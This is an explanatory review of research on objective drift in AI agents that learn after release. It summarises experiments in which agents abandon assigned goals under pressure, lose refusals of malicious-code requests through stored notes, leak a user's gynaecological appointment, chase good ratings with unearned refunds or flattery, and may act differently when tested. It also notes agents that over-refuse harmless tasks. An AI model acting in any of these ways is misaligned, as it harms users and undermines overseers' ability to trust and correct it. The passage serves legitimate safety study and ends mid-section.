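# Online and continually learning agents as testbeds for objective drift during deployment

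## What does it mean for a deployed agent to keep learning, and for its objective to drift?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, searching files and sending messages. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the network repeatedly produces an output, and a procedure scores it and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. When developers judge the result good enough, they save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and release it.

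In most commercial systems, learning stops after training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Developers still issue updates, but they do so by collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and replacing the old one. Freezing keeps test results valid because users get the same model that evaluators tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that learn after release, notes that a released checkpoint gathers a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights.

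Freezing a model also prevents useful learning. A coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat mistakes that its users have repeatedly corrected. The main technical obstacle to letting it learn is catastrophic forgetting, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) describe in *Introducing Nested Learning* as a network losing proficiency on old tasks when it learns new ones. Partly for that reason, the experimental systems are far below the scale of a consumer product, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, though a few companies already train products on live use.

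### Levels of continual learning

A system with frozen weights can still adapt. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort systems by where the adaptation is kept. A fully frozen system carries nothing from one request to the next, so a fully frozen coding assistant treats every question as its first. With in-context learning, information builds up within a single session. In an ordinary chat, for example, a correction made at the start holds for the rest of the conversation but is lost when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store that survives between sessions, such as a chatbot's memory feature or a notes file where a coding agent records a team's conventions. In parameter-based learning, the weights change after release, as in test-time training, which updates some of a model's weights on the inputs it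 is currently processing.

The levels can combine. For example, an assistant might keep notes and also update its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning (a further round of training that a user orders) and new versions from the developer, since neither is continuous or automatic. A long sequence of fine-tuning rounds, each starting from the weights the last one left, is a borderline case. From here on, "continual learning" means the parameter-based kind, including such sequences, unless another level is specified.

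Both notes and weights can make an assistant "remember", so the difference between them is easy to underrate. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) separates them by training a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then asking questions without supplying the facts, so that any fact the model retains must be in its weights. For comparison, it gives the original model the relevant fact in its prompt. Notes are also easier to remove. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody has a reliable way to remove a single learnt pattern from the weights.

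Google researchers are trying to combine learning in context with learning in the weights. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) observe that existing models cannot effectively move what they learn in context into their long-term parameters. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the proposed remedy. In a "wake" phase, the model takes input and holds new information in short-term components. In a "sleep" phase, it stops taking input, transfers that information into slower-changing weights and rehearses on examples it generates. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* when adaptation has to go into the weights and when outside scaffolding is enough, a question that remains open.

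### State, profile and trajectory

One small piece of notation covers every level. Pacchiardi and colleagues gather everything that a system carries forward at a given moment (the conversation so far, stored notes, weights) into an internal state *z*. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output *y* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). The environment returns some feedback *r*, for example a user accepting a suggestion, and an update rule then produces the next state. With *U* for the rule:

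*z*(next) = *U*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*)

In a frozen system, *U* leaves the state at its release value, so the same input always produces the same distribution of outputs, whereas in a learning system that distribution can be different a week later.

The state itself is a poor target for evaluation because it is enormous, most of it has no direct relation to behaviour, and the states of two different systems are not comparable. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with people, so they describe a person by traits rather than by genes and life history. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly define a behavioural profile *b*, a much shorter description of the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). They keep particular pieces of factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record, separate from the profile because these don't work like traits. They do the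 same with affordances, the tools and permissions that the system has in a given deployment.

As *z* changes, *b* moves, and the path *b* takes is the system's trajectory. Two copies of one release will serve different users and so follow different paths. An agent's output also affects what the user types next or which file the agent opens next, and so affects what the agent learns from. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating whole trajectories rather than one snapshot.

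Capabilities and propensities need different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, begin with the standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is σ(*a*(θ − *d*)). Here θ is the subject's ability, *d* the task's difficulty, *a* the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

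*P*(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and *A* scales the peak to 1. Take a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious subject takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, but neither error comes from bad arithmetic. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions to keep skill out of the measurement. Across six families of language models, tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that propensity can be measured separately from capability. However, the experimenters shifted these tendencies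 on purpose rather than letting them emerge from experience.

### Objective drift

An agent's objective, in the behavioural sense, is what it consistently tends to favour across situations. This differs from the reward, which is the score used in training. Suppose developers reward a coding assistant whenever a user accepts its work. The trained assistant might favour working code or code that looks finished, since either would earn the reward most of the time.

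Objective drift is a lasting, unintended change in an agent's objective. To look for it, an experimenter can take the checkpoint from release day and a later one, clear both of conversation history and notes, give them identical instructions in identical situations, and compare their choices. The change counts as lasting only if it remains after the clearing, and as unintended only if neither the developer nor the operator set out to make it. It must also appear across varied situations, because a new habit in one kind of situation does not amount to a new objective. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after training had rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. One of its propensities had clearly changed, but it would be an overstatement to say that the model had acquired an aim concerning goblins.

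In *Technical Report*, a study of frozen agents that trade shares in a simulation, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had already inferred aims from behaviour in this way. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a complex system as a rational agent with goals wherever doing so yields useful predictions, and they make no claim about what happens inside it. Their main score measures how much less an agent acts on its assigned goal under competing pressures than in an undisturbed baseline run. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that fit the goal in the baseline run and 60% in the run with competing pressures, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They use "goal drift" to mean departure from a goal stated in the instructions. Objective drift in a learning agent is broader, since the agent may depart from something that nobody wrote down.

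### One behaviour, several causes

Suppose a coding assistant learns from its users. On release day, when its changes to a program cause tests to fail, it reports the failures in 95 cases out of 100. Six months later, it reports them in 70 out of 100. The reporting rate has fallen by 25 percentage points, but we can't tell why from the drop alone.

| Possible cause | What happened | What would reveal it |
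|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Later training damaged the assistant's ability to read test logs. | Shown a log and asked how many tests failed, it miscounts. |
| New knowledge | It learnt that some tests in this project fail at random and mean nothing. | The release-day copy, with that fact in its prompt, omits the same failures. |
| Changed affordance | An administrator removed its access to the test program. | With access restored, it reports failures again. |
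| Changed instruction | Someone added a line asking for two-sentence summaries. | Without the line, it reports failures again. |
| Changed wishes | The team is building a throwaway prototype and does not want failures listed. | Working for a team that does want them, it reports failures again. |
| Objective drift | Users accepted work more readily when the summary looked clean, and the updates strengthened clean summaries. | It reads logs correctly, has its old instructions, works for people who want failures reported, and still omits them, even in unfamiliar projects. |

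The mechanism in the last row doesn't require malice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar mechanism in an imagined assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update as users accept or reject its suggestions. Users who push back on a refusal often have a legitimate purpose. CodeBot learns this pattern over thousands of exchanges and refuses less often.

Drift is hardest to distinguish from a change in what the agent believes users want. After months of feedback, an assistant may still aim to give users what they want but now expect that they do not want bad news. If only that belief has changed, a plain statement from a user ("list every failure") should restore the old behaviour at once. If the omissions persist after that, and related ones appear, such as suppressed compiler warnings or unmentioned doubts about a risky data migration, drift becomes the better explanation.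 Several causes may also operate together, each accounting for part of the 25 points.

The level at which the assistant learned is a separate question. A line in its notes file saying that the team dislikes long reports could produce the same silence, and deleting the line would end it. None of these checks can rule out, from behaviour alone, that a learning model has come to behave more carefully whenever a situation resembles a test. If it has, the checks would measure little beyond how it behaves when tested.

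### Bounded, legible and shared updates

Learning agents differ in ways that affect how far drift could go and who would notice. Subramani, Arike and colleagues draw three distinctions, each presented as a spectrum, in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the research group Aether's 2026 series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*.

An agent's updates are bounded if something limits how far it can move from the checkpoint that evaluators tested, and unbounded otherwise. An operator could bound the coding assistant's updates by resetting its weights every Monday. *In-Cell Learning* sets a stricter limit by confining training to changes that leave the released file unchanged, and it proves that training cannot leave that region. Such a limit applies to the weights, though, and a model that has learnt anything will answer some questions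 differently, so evaluators still need to measure how much behaviour can change within a given bound.

An update is legible if a person can read it, as with an edit to a notes file. A change spread over millions of weights is normally opaque, although Subramani and colleagues say researchers may find ways to interpret some weight updates. If the assistant kept quiet about failed tests because of a sentence in its notes file, a reviewer could find that sentence.

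Sharing is the extent to which what one copy learns reaches other copies. An assistant that learns separately for each team can go wrong for one team without affecting the others. If all copies draw on a common memory or common weight updates, a lesson from one office reaches every other office. Several coding agents that work from the same instruction file are an early and mild case. The three properties vary independently; for example, a common notes file is shared and legible, while a private set of weight changes is neither. Subramani and colleagues consider the risks much more severe when updates are both unbounded and opaque, and they think sharing adds to the danger when the memories are opaque.

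### What a testbed is

A testbed is a controlled setup for producing and measuring a phenomenon. Arike and colleagues chose share trading because profit and low carbon emissions conflict, and because purchases and sales can be counted, so the researchers don't have to rely on a model's own account of its motives. A testbed for the coding assistant might use projects with planted faults and simulated users who accept or reject each piece of work. The assistant's weights would update after every batch. The experimenters would periodically pause the learning and run the checks in the table on both the assistant and a frozen control, a copy that received the same tasks with learning switched off.

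Researchers usually choose conditions that are likely to produce drift. A positive result therefore shows that those conditions can produce drift, and roughly how much, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. A testbed also does not need to contain a learning agent. In the trading simulation, as in most experiments on drift in language-model agents, the weights stay fixed and only the context grows.

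## What have tests on agents with frozen weights found?

Some researchers let an agent with frozen weights accumulate only a conversation history and check whether it departs from its instructions. Others also let it rewrite files that it will read later, such as notes, standing instructions and small programs.

### Trading under pressure

In Arike and colleagues' trading simulation, a language model manages a portfolio at a fictional fund, Apex Capital. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) sets one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each trading quarter, the agent reads growth forecasts, looks up emissions with a tool, and buys or sells shares. The two goals conflict because the high-emission shares grow much faster than the others.

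The pressure comes through messages. Depending on the goal, news articles describe rivals prospering with the opposite strategy, and clients and staff send unhappy emails. Co-workers interrupt with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts to drift, articles praise the new direction. No message tells the agent to change its goal, but a pension fund might write that it needs a 7% return to pay its retirees. Such appeals to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands, which suggests that the pressure works through tendencies the models already had from training.

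Arike and colleagues ran four models from 2024 for 30 quarters, with 20 random seeds per condition. When the prompt only named the goal, agents told to maximise profits finished with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible drift. Agents told to minimise emissions finished between 0.25 and 0.37. With the profit goal, the more capable models drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt included two more sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other. Much of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable response to a vague prompt.

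In a harder version, the prompt sets low emissions as the final goal but tells the agent to maximise profits first, until the fund reaches $5 billion. The agent has to notice for itself when that happens and change course. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the scoring covered the 10 quarters after it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest condition it kept a few that it should have sold. In general, agents were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones.

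To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the user messages but replaced the agent's past replies with a nonsense sentence. Agents did worse afterwards when the transcript held more nonsense, which suggests they may have been copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

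### Inheriting another agent's drift

If agents copy patterns from the transcript, a strong agent should go wrong when it takes over a bad one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in the same simulation with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both the standard and the "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A thinking version reasons at length before it acts. For each quarter *t*, they computed:

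*GD*(*t*) = 0.5 − 0.5 · (*A* − *M*) / *T*

Here *A* is the money in shares that fit the goal, *M* is the money in shares that oppose it, and *T* is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in shares that fit the goal and 20% in shares that oppose it scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that sells the opposing shares can return to zero.

Under the original pressure, with profit as the goal, all the newer models showed little or no drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o mini's drifting runs for 10 more quarters, with profit still the goal in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini adopted the drift and usually increased it. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1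 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

When the goal changed after a first phase of 32 quarters, GPT-5.1 was the only model that reliably returned to zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but left the old holdings alone. In one run without an inherited transcript, Qwen3-235B named its weakest shares as candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use the whole budget, but it could equally be excessive caution about permissions. Wording mattered for GPT-5-mini, which no longer followed the goal perfectly when the researchers removed the sentence about reinvesting existing holdings.

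An agent's own past actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues ran each model for 15 quarters with the profit goal, then edited the system prompt to demand low emissions and continued the run. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude switched to the new goal. A model's general tendency to follow the system prompt was a poor predictor of drift. Qwen3-235B readily inherited drift, even though it followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT family when a user message openly contradicted that prompt.

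These results come from very few transcripts, and they did not fully hold in a second setting. In that setting, the agent managed an emergency-room queue under orders to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure came from deaths and threats of bad publicity. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Drift scores do not measure whether an agent acts morally, since an agent that "drifts" in this setting is putting the sickest patients first.

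### Falling back on trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied the question in software work. Their agent completed 12 tasks in a row in one codebase, under a written constraint that favoured one value over another. In some runs, the researchers planted comments in the code in favour of the opposite value. For each pair of values, they tested constraints favouring each value in turn, with and without the comments, and ran each condition ten times. They used an automatic search of the code to check whether the agent had kept to the constraint.

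How much the agents drifted depended heavily on which value the instruction favoured. When GPT-5 mini was told to save time by skipping a repeat security check and comments argued for security, it was disobeying in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little under the reverse instruction. When told to export user records without anonymising them, it complied if there were no comments but almost always disobeyed if there were. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 instead dropped an instruction to protect privacy when comments complained of lost accuracy.

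Some of the apparent drift was probably error. In one condition without pressure, the code search showed violations rising, but a second model used to check for deliberate violations did not confirm them. The deliberate violations most likely occurred because the model had preferred security or privacy from the start and the accumulating comments gave that preference increasing weight against the instruction.

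### Agents that learn through notes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that store and reuse lessons. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds, writing notes on strategies as it went. They then put those notes in its prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the notes, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% ended in a successful attack. With the notes, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% ended in a successful attack. In the remaining 25%, it neither refused nor fully delivered.

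The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as the notes. The original prompt only called the model a helpful coding assistant, while the later one also invited it to learn from previous successful tasks. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. So the framing explains part of the drop in refusals, but that instruction recovered only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost.

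In a second experiment, agents picked up the wrong idea of success from their notes. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three successful past episodes, three failed ones and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose whatever had earned good ratings before, even against the interests of the user or the business. They never did so without the past episodes. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. However, the episodes were handwritten and the customer-service prompt defined success as a high satisfaction score, so the design pushed the agent strongly towards the wrong target.

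In a live version, the memories built up on their own as a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests. The researchers tested the agent on ten fixed queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then deteriorated sharply. The logs showed that shortly before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. One scenario and ten queries are weak evidence that such changes are usually abrupt.

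Even the arrangement of steps around a model can alter the outcome. Shao and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to improve a coding workflow, and refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three drafts and selected among them, and the selection step tended to prefer the more detailed draft, which could also be the more harmful one. The model was the same throughout. (The researchers also found safety losses in models that retrain their own weights.)

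Neither memory experiment rules out that a longer prompt weakens refusals whatever it contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked for that. They let seven models collect notes from harmless web or household tasks and then gave them harmful ones. When the agents worked from a fixed stock of such notes, the share of harmful tasks they carried out rose for every model on all three benchmarks. For five models whose notes accumulated as they worked, the researchers also removed the notes and padded the system instructions to the same length. On harmful browser tasks, the results were:

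| Model | Without notes | With notes | Padded instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone had very little effect, so the content of the notes must account for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to notes from harmless tasks, which describe how to get things done and contain almost nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more notes at a time made behaviour worse, even though each note was harmless by itself. Adding notes about refusals to harmful requests limited the damage, but the agents then began to refuse harmless tasks too.

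Harmful actions increased partly because the agents became more skilled. The researchers read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the household benchmark, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, came mainly from notes that corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task because its commands were malformed. A count of harmful actions therefore combines gains in skill with a greater willingness to comply.

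### SEABench

Before-and-after comparisons don't show whether a particular failure came from something the agent had learned or from chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each evolving agent beside a paired agent that does not evolve. Both are personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files including emails, calendars, finances and health records. The evolving agent can revise one kind of file, either its standing instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills.

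The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of three kinds of file, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. The harms are privacy violations, carrying a rule into a context where it does not belong, asserting things without evidence, and skipping authorisation. Each sequence has five learning tasks followed by five safety tests, which makes 480 tasks in all. Das and colleagues build and run a sequence as follows:

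1. They draft 12 candidate learning tasks and 12 candidate safety tests.
2. They keep five learning tasks that lead the agent to make a useful change to the intended kind of file, and five safety tests that the non-evolving agent completes safely.
3. A language model critiques and rewrites each learning task up to five times without changing its basic intent. The search favours versions that the evolving agent completes and learns something relevant from, while the non-evolving agent fails at its first attempt. The evolving agent gets feedback on whether it finished the task, but never on whether it acted safely.
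4. They switch learning off and run both agents on the safety tests in fresh sessions. The rewriting continues, now in search of versions where the evolved agent fails and its partner stays safe.
5. A judge model rates, on a five-point scale, how far the failure traces back to an earlier self-update. Das and colleagues attribute the failure to learning if the rating is at least 4.

In one sequence, Grok 4.3 had written itself a rule that it could share health, identity and financial details whenever a request involved family coordination. Its task in a later test was to send a friend the user's "usual complete coordination note" about possibly being late for dinner. The agent told the friend about a gynaecological check-up, including the doctor's name and the time.

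Across three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the non-evolving agents failed none. The evolved agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%. The search looks for failures and keeps tests that the non-evolving agent passes, so the zero failure rate results from how the tests were selected. Neither failure rate estimates how common such failures are in ordinary use.

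The full pool of candidate tests gives a less selected comparison. Over 3,435 attempts each, the evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the non-evolving agents 833 times (24%). Only the evolved agent failed on 514 candidates, and only the non-evolving agent failed on 242. This is strong evidence that learning raised the failure rate within this pool. A single pair of runs can still mislead, because the agent that had learned nothing was quite often the only one to fail. The pool is not a random sample of an assistant's work, because the rewriting steered it towards tests that separate the two agents. Some of the wording may also favour the non-evolving agent, since only the evolved agent could have stored a meaning for a request such as the "usual" note.

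Failures were most frequent when agents revised their tools and skills (55.8%), compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent, for example, built a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. These differences also depend on how well the search worked for each kind of file, so they are weak evidence for ranking the risks. The scoring looks sound, because the safety judge missed no failures and raised only two false alarms when compared with human labels on 70 responses. The paired agent lacks everything its partner learned, so comparing the two cannot trace a failure to one particular note. That would require a copy that differed only in that note, which Das and colleagues leave to future work.

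### What these designs can vary

If the model's weights stay fixed, an experimenter can change almost everything around it, including how firmly the prompt states the goal, who applies pressure, whose transcript the agent inherits, and which notes it can read. The experimenter can also return to any point in a run, change one thing, and rerun the agent from there. Most of the causal findings above came from changes of this kind, such as Zhao and colleagues' padded instructions.

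In all of these experiments, however, deleting the transcript and the agent's files restores the agent as it was at release, whatever drift score it had reached. Objective drift has to persist after that deletion, so none of these experiments could have detected it.

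## Which causes of drift need changing weights?

Experiments on frozen agents might predict how a learning agent will change, even though they cannot detect objective drift. If the same causes act on both kinds of agent, a test with notes could replace a test with weight updates and use fewer resources.

### The argument against relying on frozen agents

The reasons for doubt come mainly from Subramani and colleagues, in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, and from Pacchiardi and colleagues. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

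1. Some agents will keep changing their weights after release, in response to what happens in use.
2. Some causes of lasting change in an agent's objective work through those weight changes.
3. An agent with fixed weights, whatever notes it keeps, does not undergo those causes, or anything that reliably predicts their effects.

*Conclusion:* a finding that frozen agents drift little is weak evidence that learning agents will drift little.

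The conclusion is about evidence, so it would still hold if learning agents turned out to be very stable. Whether companies will build such agents is a forecast, but researchers can already examine whether a given cause of drift requires the weights to change. The answer differs from one cause to another.

### Reward during deployment

Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad conduct. An agent that learns in use may get most of its training from tasks that nobody chose with its conduct in mind. Subramani and colleagues describe this as an extra phase of training to do well at whatever job the agent has. They compare it to the way people who bill by the hour become less honest about their time. Of the behaviours the agent already shows occasionally, training makes those that earn more reward more common.

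Agents with frozen weights can show some of this drift. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) put an agent's past decisions and rewards into its prompt and left its weights unchanged. The agent could solve maths problems with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 units from its reward, or by unaided reasoning, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. They gave each agent up to five easy problems, which it could usually solve without the tool, and then tested it on hard ones. A small Qwen3 model previously trained to use the tool used it on 57.3% of hard problems with no history and on 17.2% after five easy problems. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The past rewards changed the agent's behaviour, but this may be a change of belief rather than of objective, because an agent that has met only easy problems has some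 reason to believe that the tool is unnecessary.

Small differences in reward are much harder to pick up from notes and transcripts than through weight updates. Suppose users approve of flattering replies 65% of the time and of honest ones 60% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, someone reading the logs would need about 1,500 replies of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the gap. If the agent flatters in 1% of its replies, that means about 150,000 conversations. Training uses the same information, but it works without anyone noticing the pattern. Each update moves the weights a little, and over enough conversations the effect of the gap outweighs the noise.

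### A worked example: flattery

Let *p* be the probability that the model flatters, and let θ be its logit, the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 1%, θ is about −4.60. Treat θ as the model's only weight, and count approval as a reward of 1 and disapproval as 0. The average reward is then:

*J* = 0.65*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) = 0.60 + 0.05*p*

Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of techniques for reinforcement learning on language models, take each reply's reward, subtract a baseline *b*, and multiply the result by the gradient of the log-probability of that reply. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general formula. Here the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − *p* for a flattering reply and −*p* for an honest one. Averaged over both kinds of reply, the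 update is:

*p*(0.65 − *b*)(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)(0.60 − *b*)*p* = 0.05*p*(1 − *p*)

The baseline cancels, so with a learning rate of 1, each update adds 0.05*p*(1 − *p*) to θ. This is only about 0.0005 at the start, because the model produces very few flattering replies for the updates to strengthen. The steps grow as flattery becomes more common.

To find how long the change takes, treat the updates as a continuous process with dθ/d*t* = 0.05*p*(1 − *p*). Since 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) equals 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ), integration gives:

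0.05*t* = *F*(θ) − *F*(θ at the start), where *F*(θ) = 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)

*F* is about −108.2 at the start and 0 when *p* is 50%, so the model reaches 50% after 108.2/0.05, or roughly 2,160, updates.

| Updates | Share of replies that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 500 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 1,500 | 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 16% |
| 2,160 | 50% |
| 2,430 | 90% |

The users and the reward are the same in every row. An evaluator who stopped after 1,000 updates would need about 2,300 test prompts per checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the rise in flattery, which would be one percentage point. A frozen control would flatter 1% of the time throughout.

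The example leaves a lot out. Real updates use a limited sample of replies, so chance would make the path noisier, and an unlucky run might almost eliminate flattery before the gap had much effect. Users might also tire of flattery, which would close the gap. And a single logit describes only one habit, so a change in it doesn't amount to objective drift.

### Penalties and a moving reference

Developers often limit this kind of movement with a KL penalty. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum by setting the derivative to zero while keeping the probabilities summing to 1:

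π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here π_ref(*y*) is the reference model's probability of reply *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and *Z* scales the total to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. For the flattery model, divide the probability of flattery by that of honesty, so that *Z* cancels, and take logarithms:

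θ\* = θ_ref + (0.65 − 0.60)/β

At β = 0.05 the logit rises by exactly 1, from −4.60 to −3.60, and flattery settles near 2.7% however long training continues.

The limit holds only while the reference stays put. Suppose the developer runs learning in cycles and takes the latest checkpoint as the new reference each time. The logit then rises by another 1 in every cycle:

| Completed cycles | Share of replies that flatter |
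|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 5 | 60% |

Ackermann and colleagues show that, in general, the optimum after *i* such cycles is the same as with one fixed penalty of strength β/*i*. Five cycles at 0.05 therefore reach the same optimum as one fixed penalty of 0.01. The penalty still delays the drift. The table assumes that every cycle runs to its optimum, and in this model the first cycle needs about 3,200 updates to cover 95% of the distance. More frequent resets weaken the penalty, because it has no effect when the model and its reference are identical. Resetting after every update would produce the same path as training without a penalty.

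Developers have moved the reference in practice. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers trained a small reasoning model for an unusually long time and found that the penalty could come to dominate training and shrink the updates, so they occasionally replaced the reference with a recent snapshot, especially when progress stalled or test scores fell. Their rewards came mostly from maths, code and puzzles with checkable answers, which leave less room for flattery than user approval does.

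Resets don't always make reward errors worse. On a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, apparently by steering training towards regions where the reward model was more accurate. However, their theory does not cover a reward that is consistently wrong across a region, as approval is in the flattery example.

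The same experiments show that a fixed penalty can be worth having. In one, a model learned school maths from scores given by another language model. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. A developer of a learning agent could keep the release checkpoint as the permanent reference, though the penalty would then hold back useful learning as well.

### Overwriting earlier safety training

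A frozen model gets no further training that could undo its safety training. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage, which a learning agent loses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that refusals and skills share weights, with no barrier between them, so an update meant to teach a new programming library may also disturb whatever makes the model refuse to write malware.

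*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as a form of forgetting, in which later training, even on harmless data, can disturb parameters that safe behaviour depends on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that later training tends to pull the model back towards its weights from before safety training, with which it does not behave safely. This tendency is known as elasticity. The paper proposes filtering out the training examples that contribute most to the loss of safety.

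This can happen even if no user rewards harmful behaviour and the model forms no new aim, because old tendencies can return. Their return may not reflect an aim either, since the model may have lost a skill, such as recognising dangerous requests.

An agent with frozen weights cannot lose its safety training. Notes can make it refuse less often, but they leave that training intact, so an experiment with notes can't be used to estimate how much of it would survive a year of weight updates. Weight updates can also repair such losses. Subramani and colleagues suggest that developers could give a learning agent a little character training every day before putting it back into use.

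### Narrow updates with wide effects

A model uses the same weights in many situations, so training in one can change its behaviour in another. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, showed that this can happen even when the training examples contain no misconduct.

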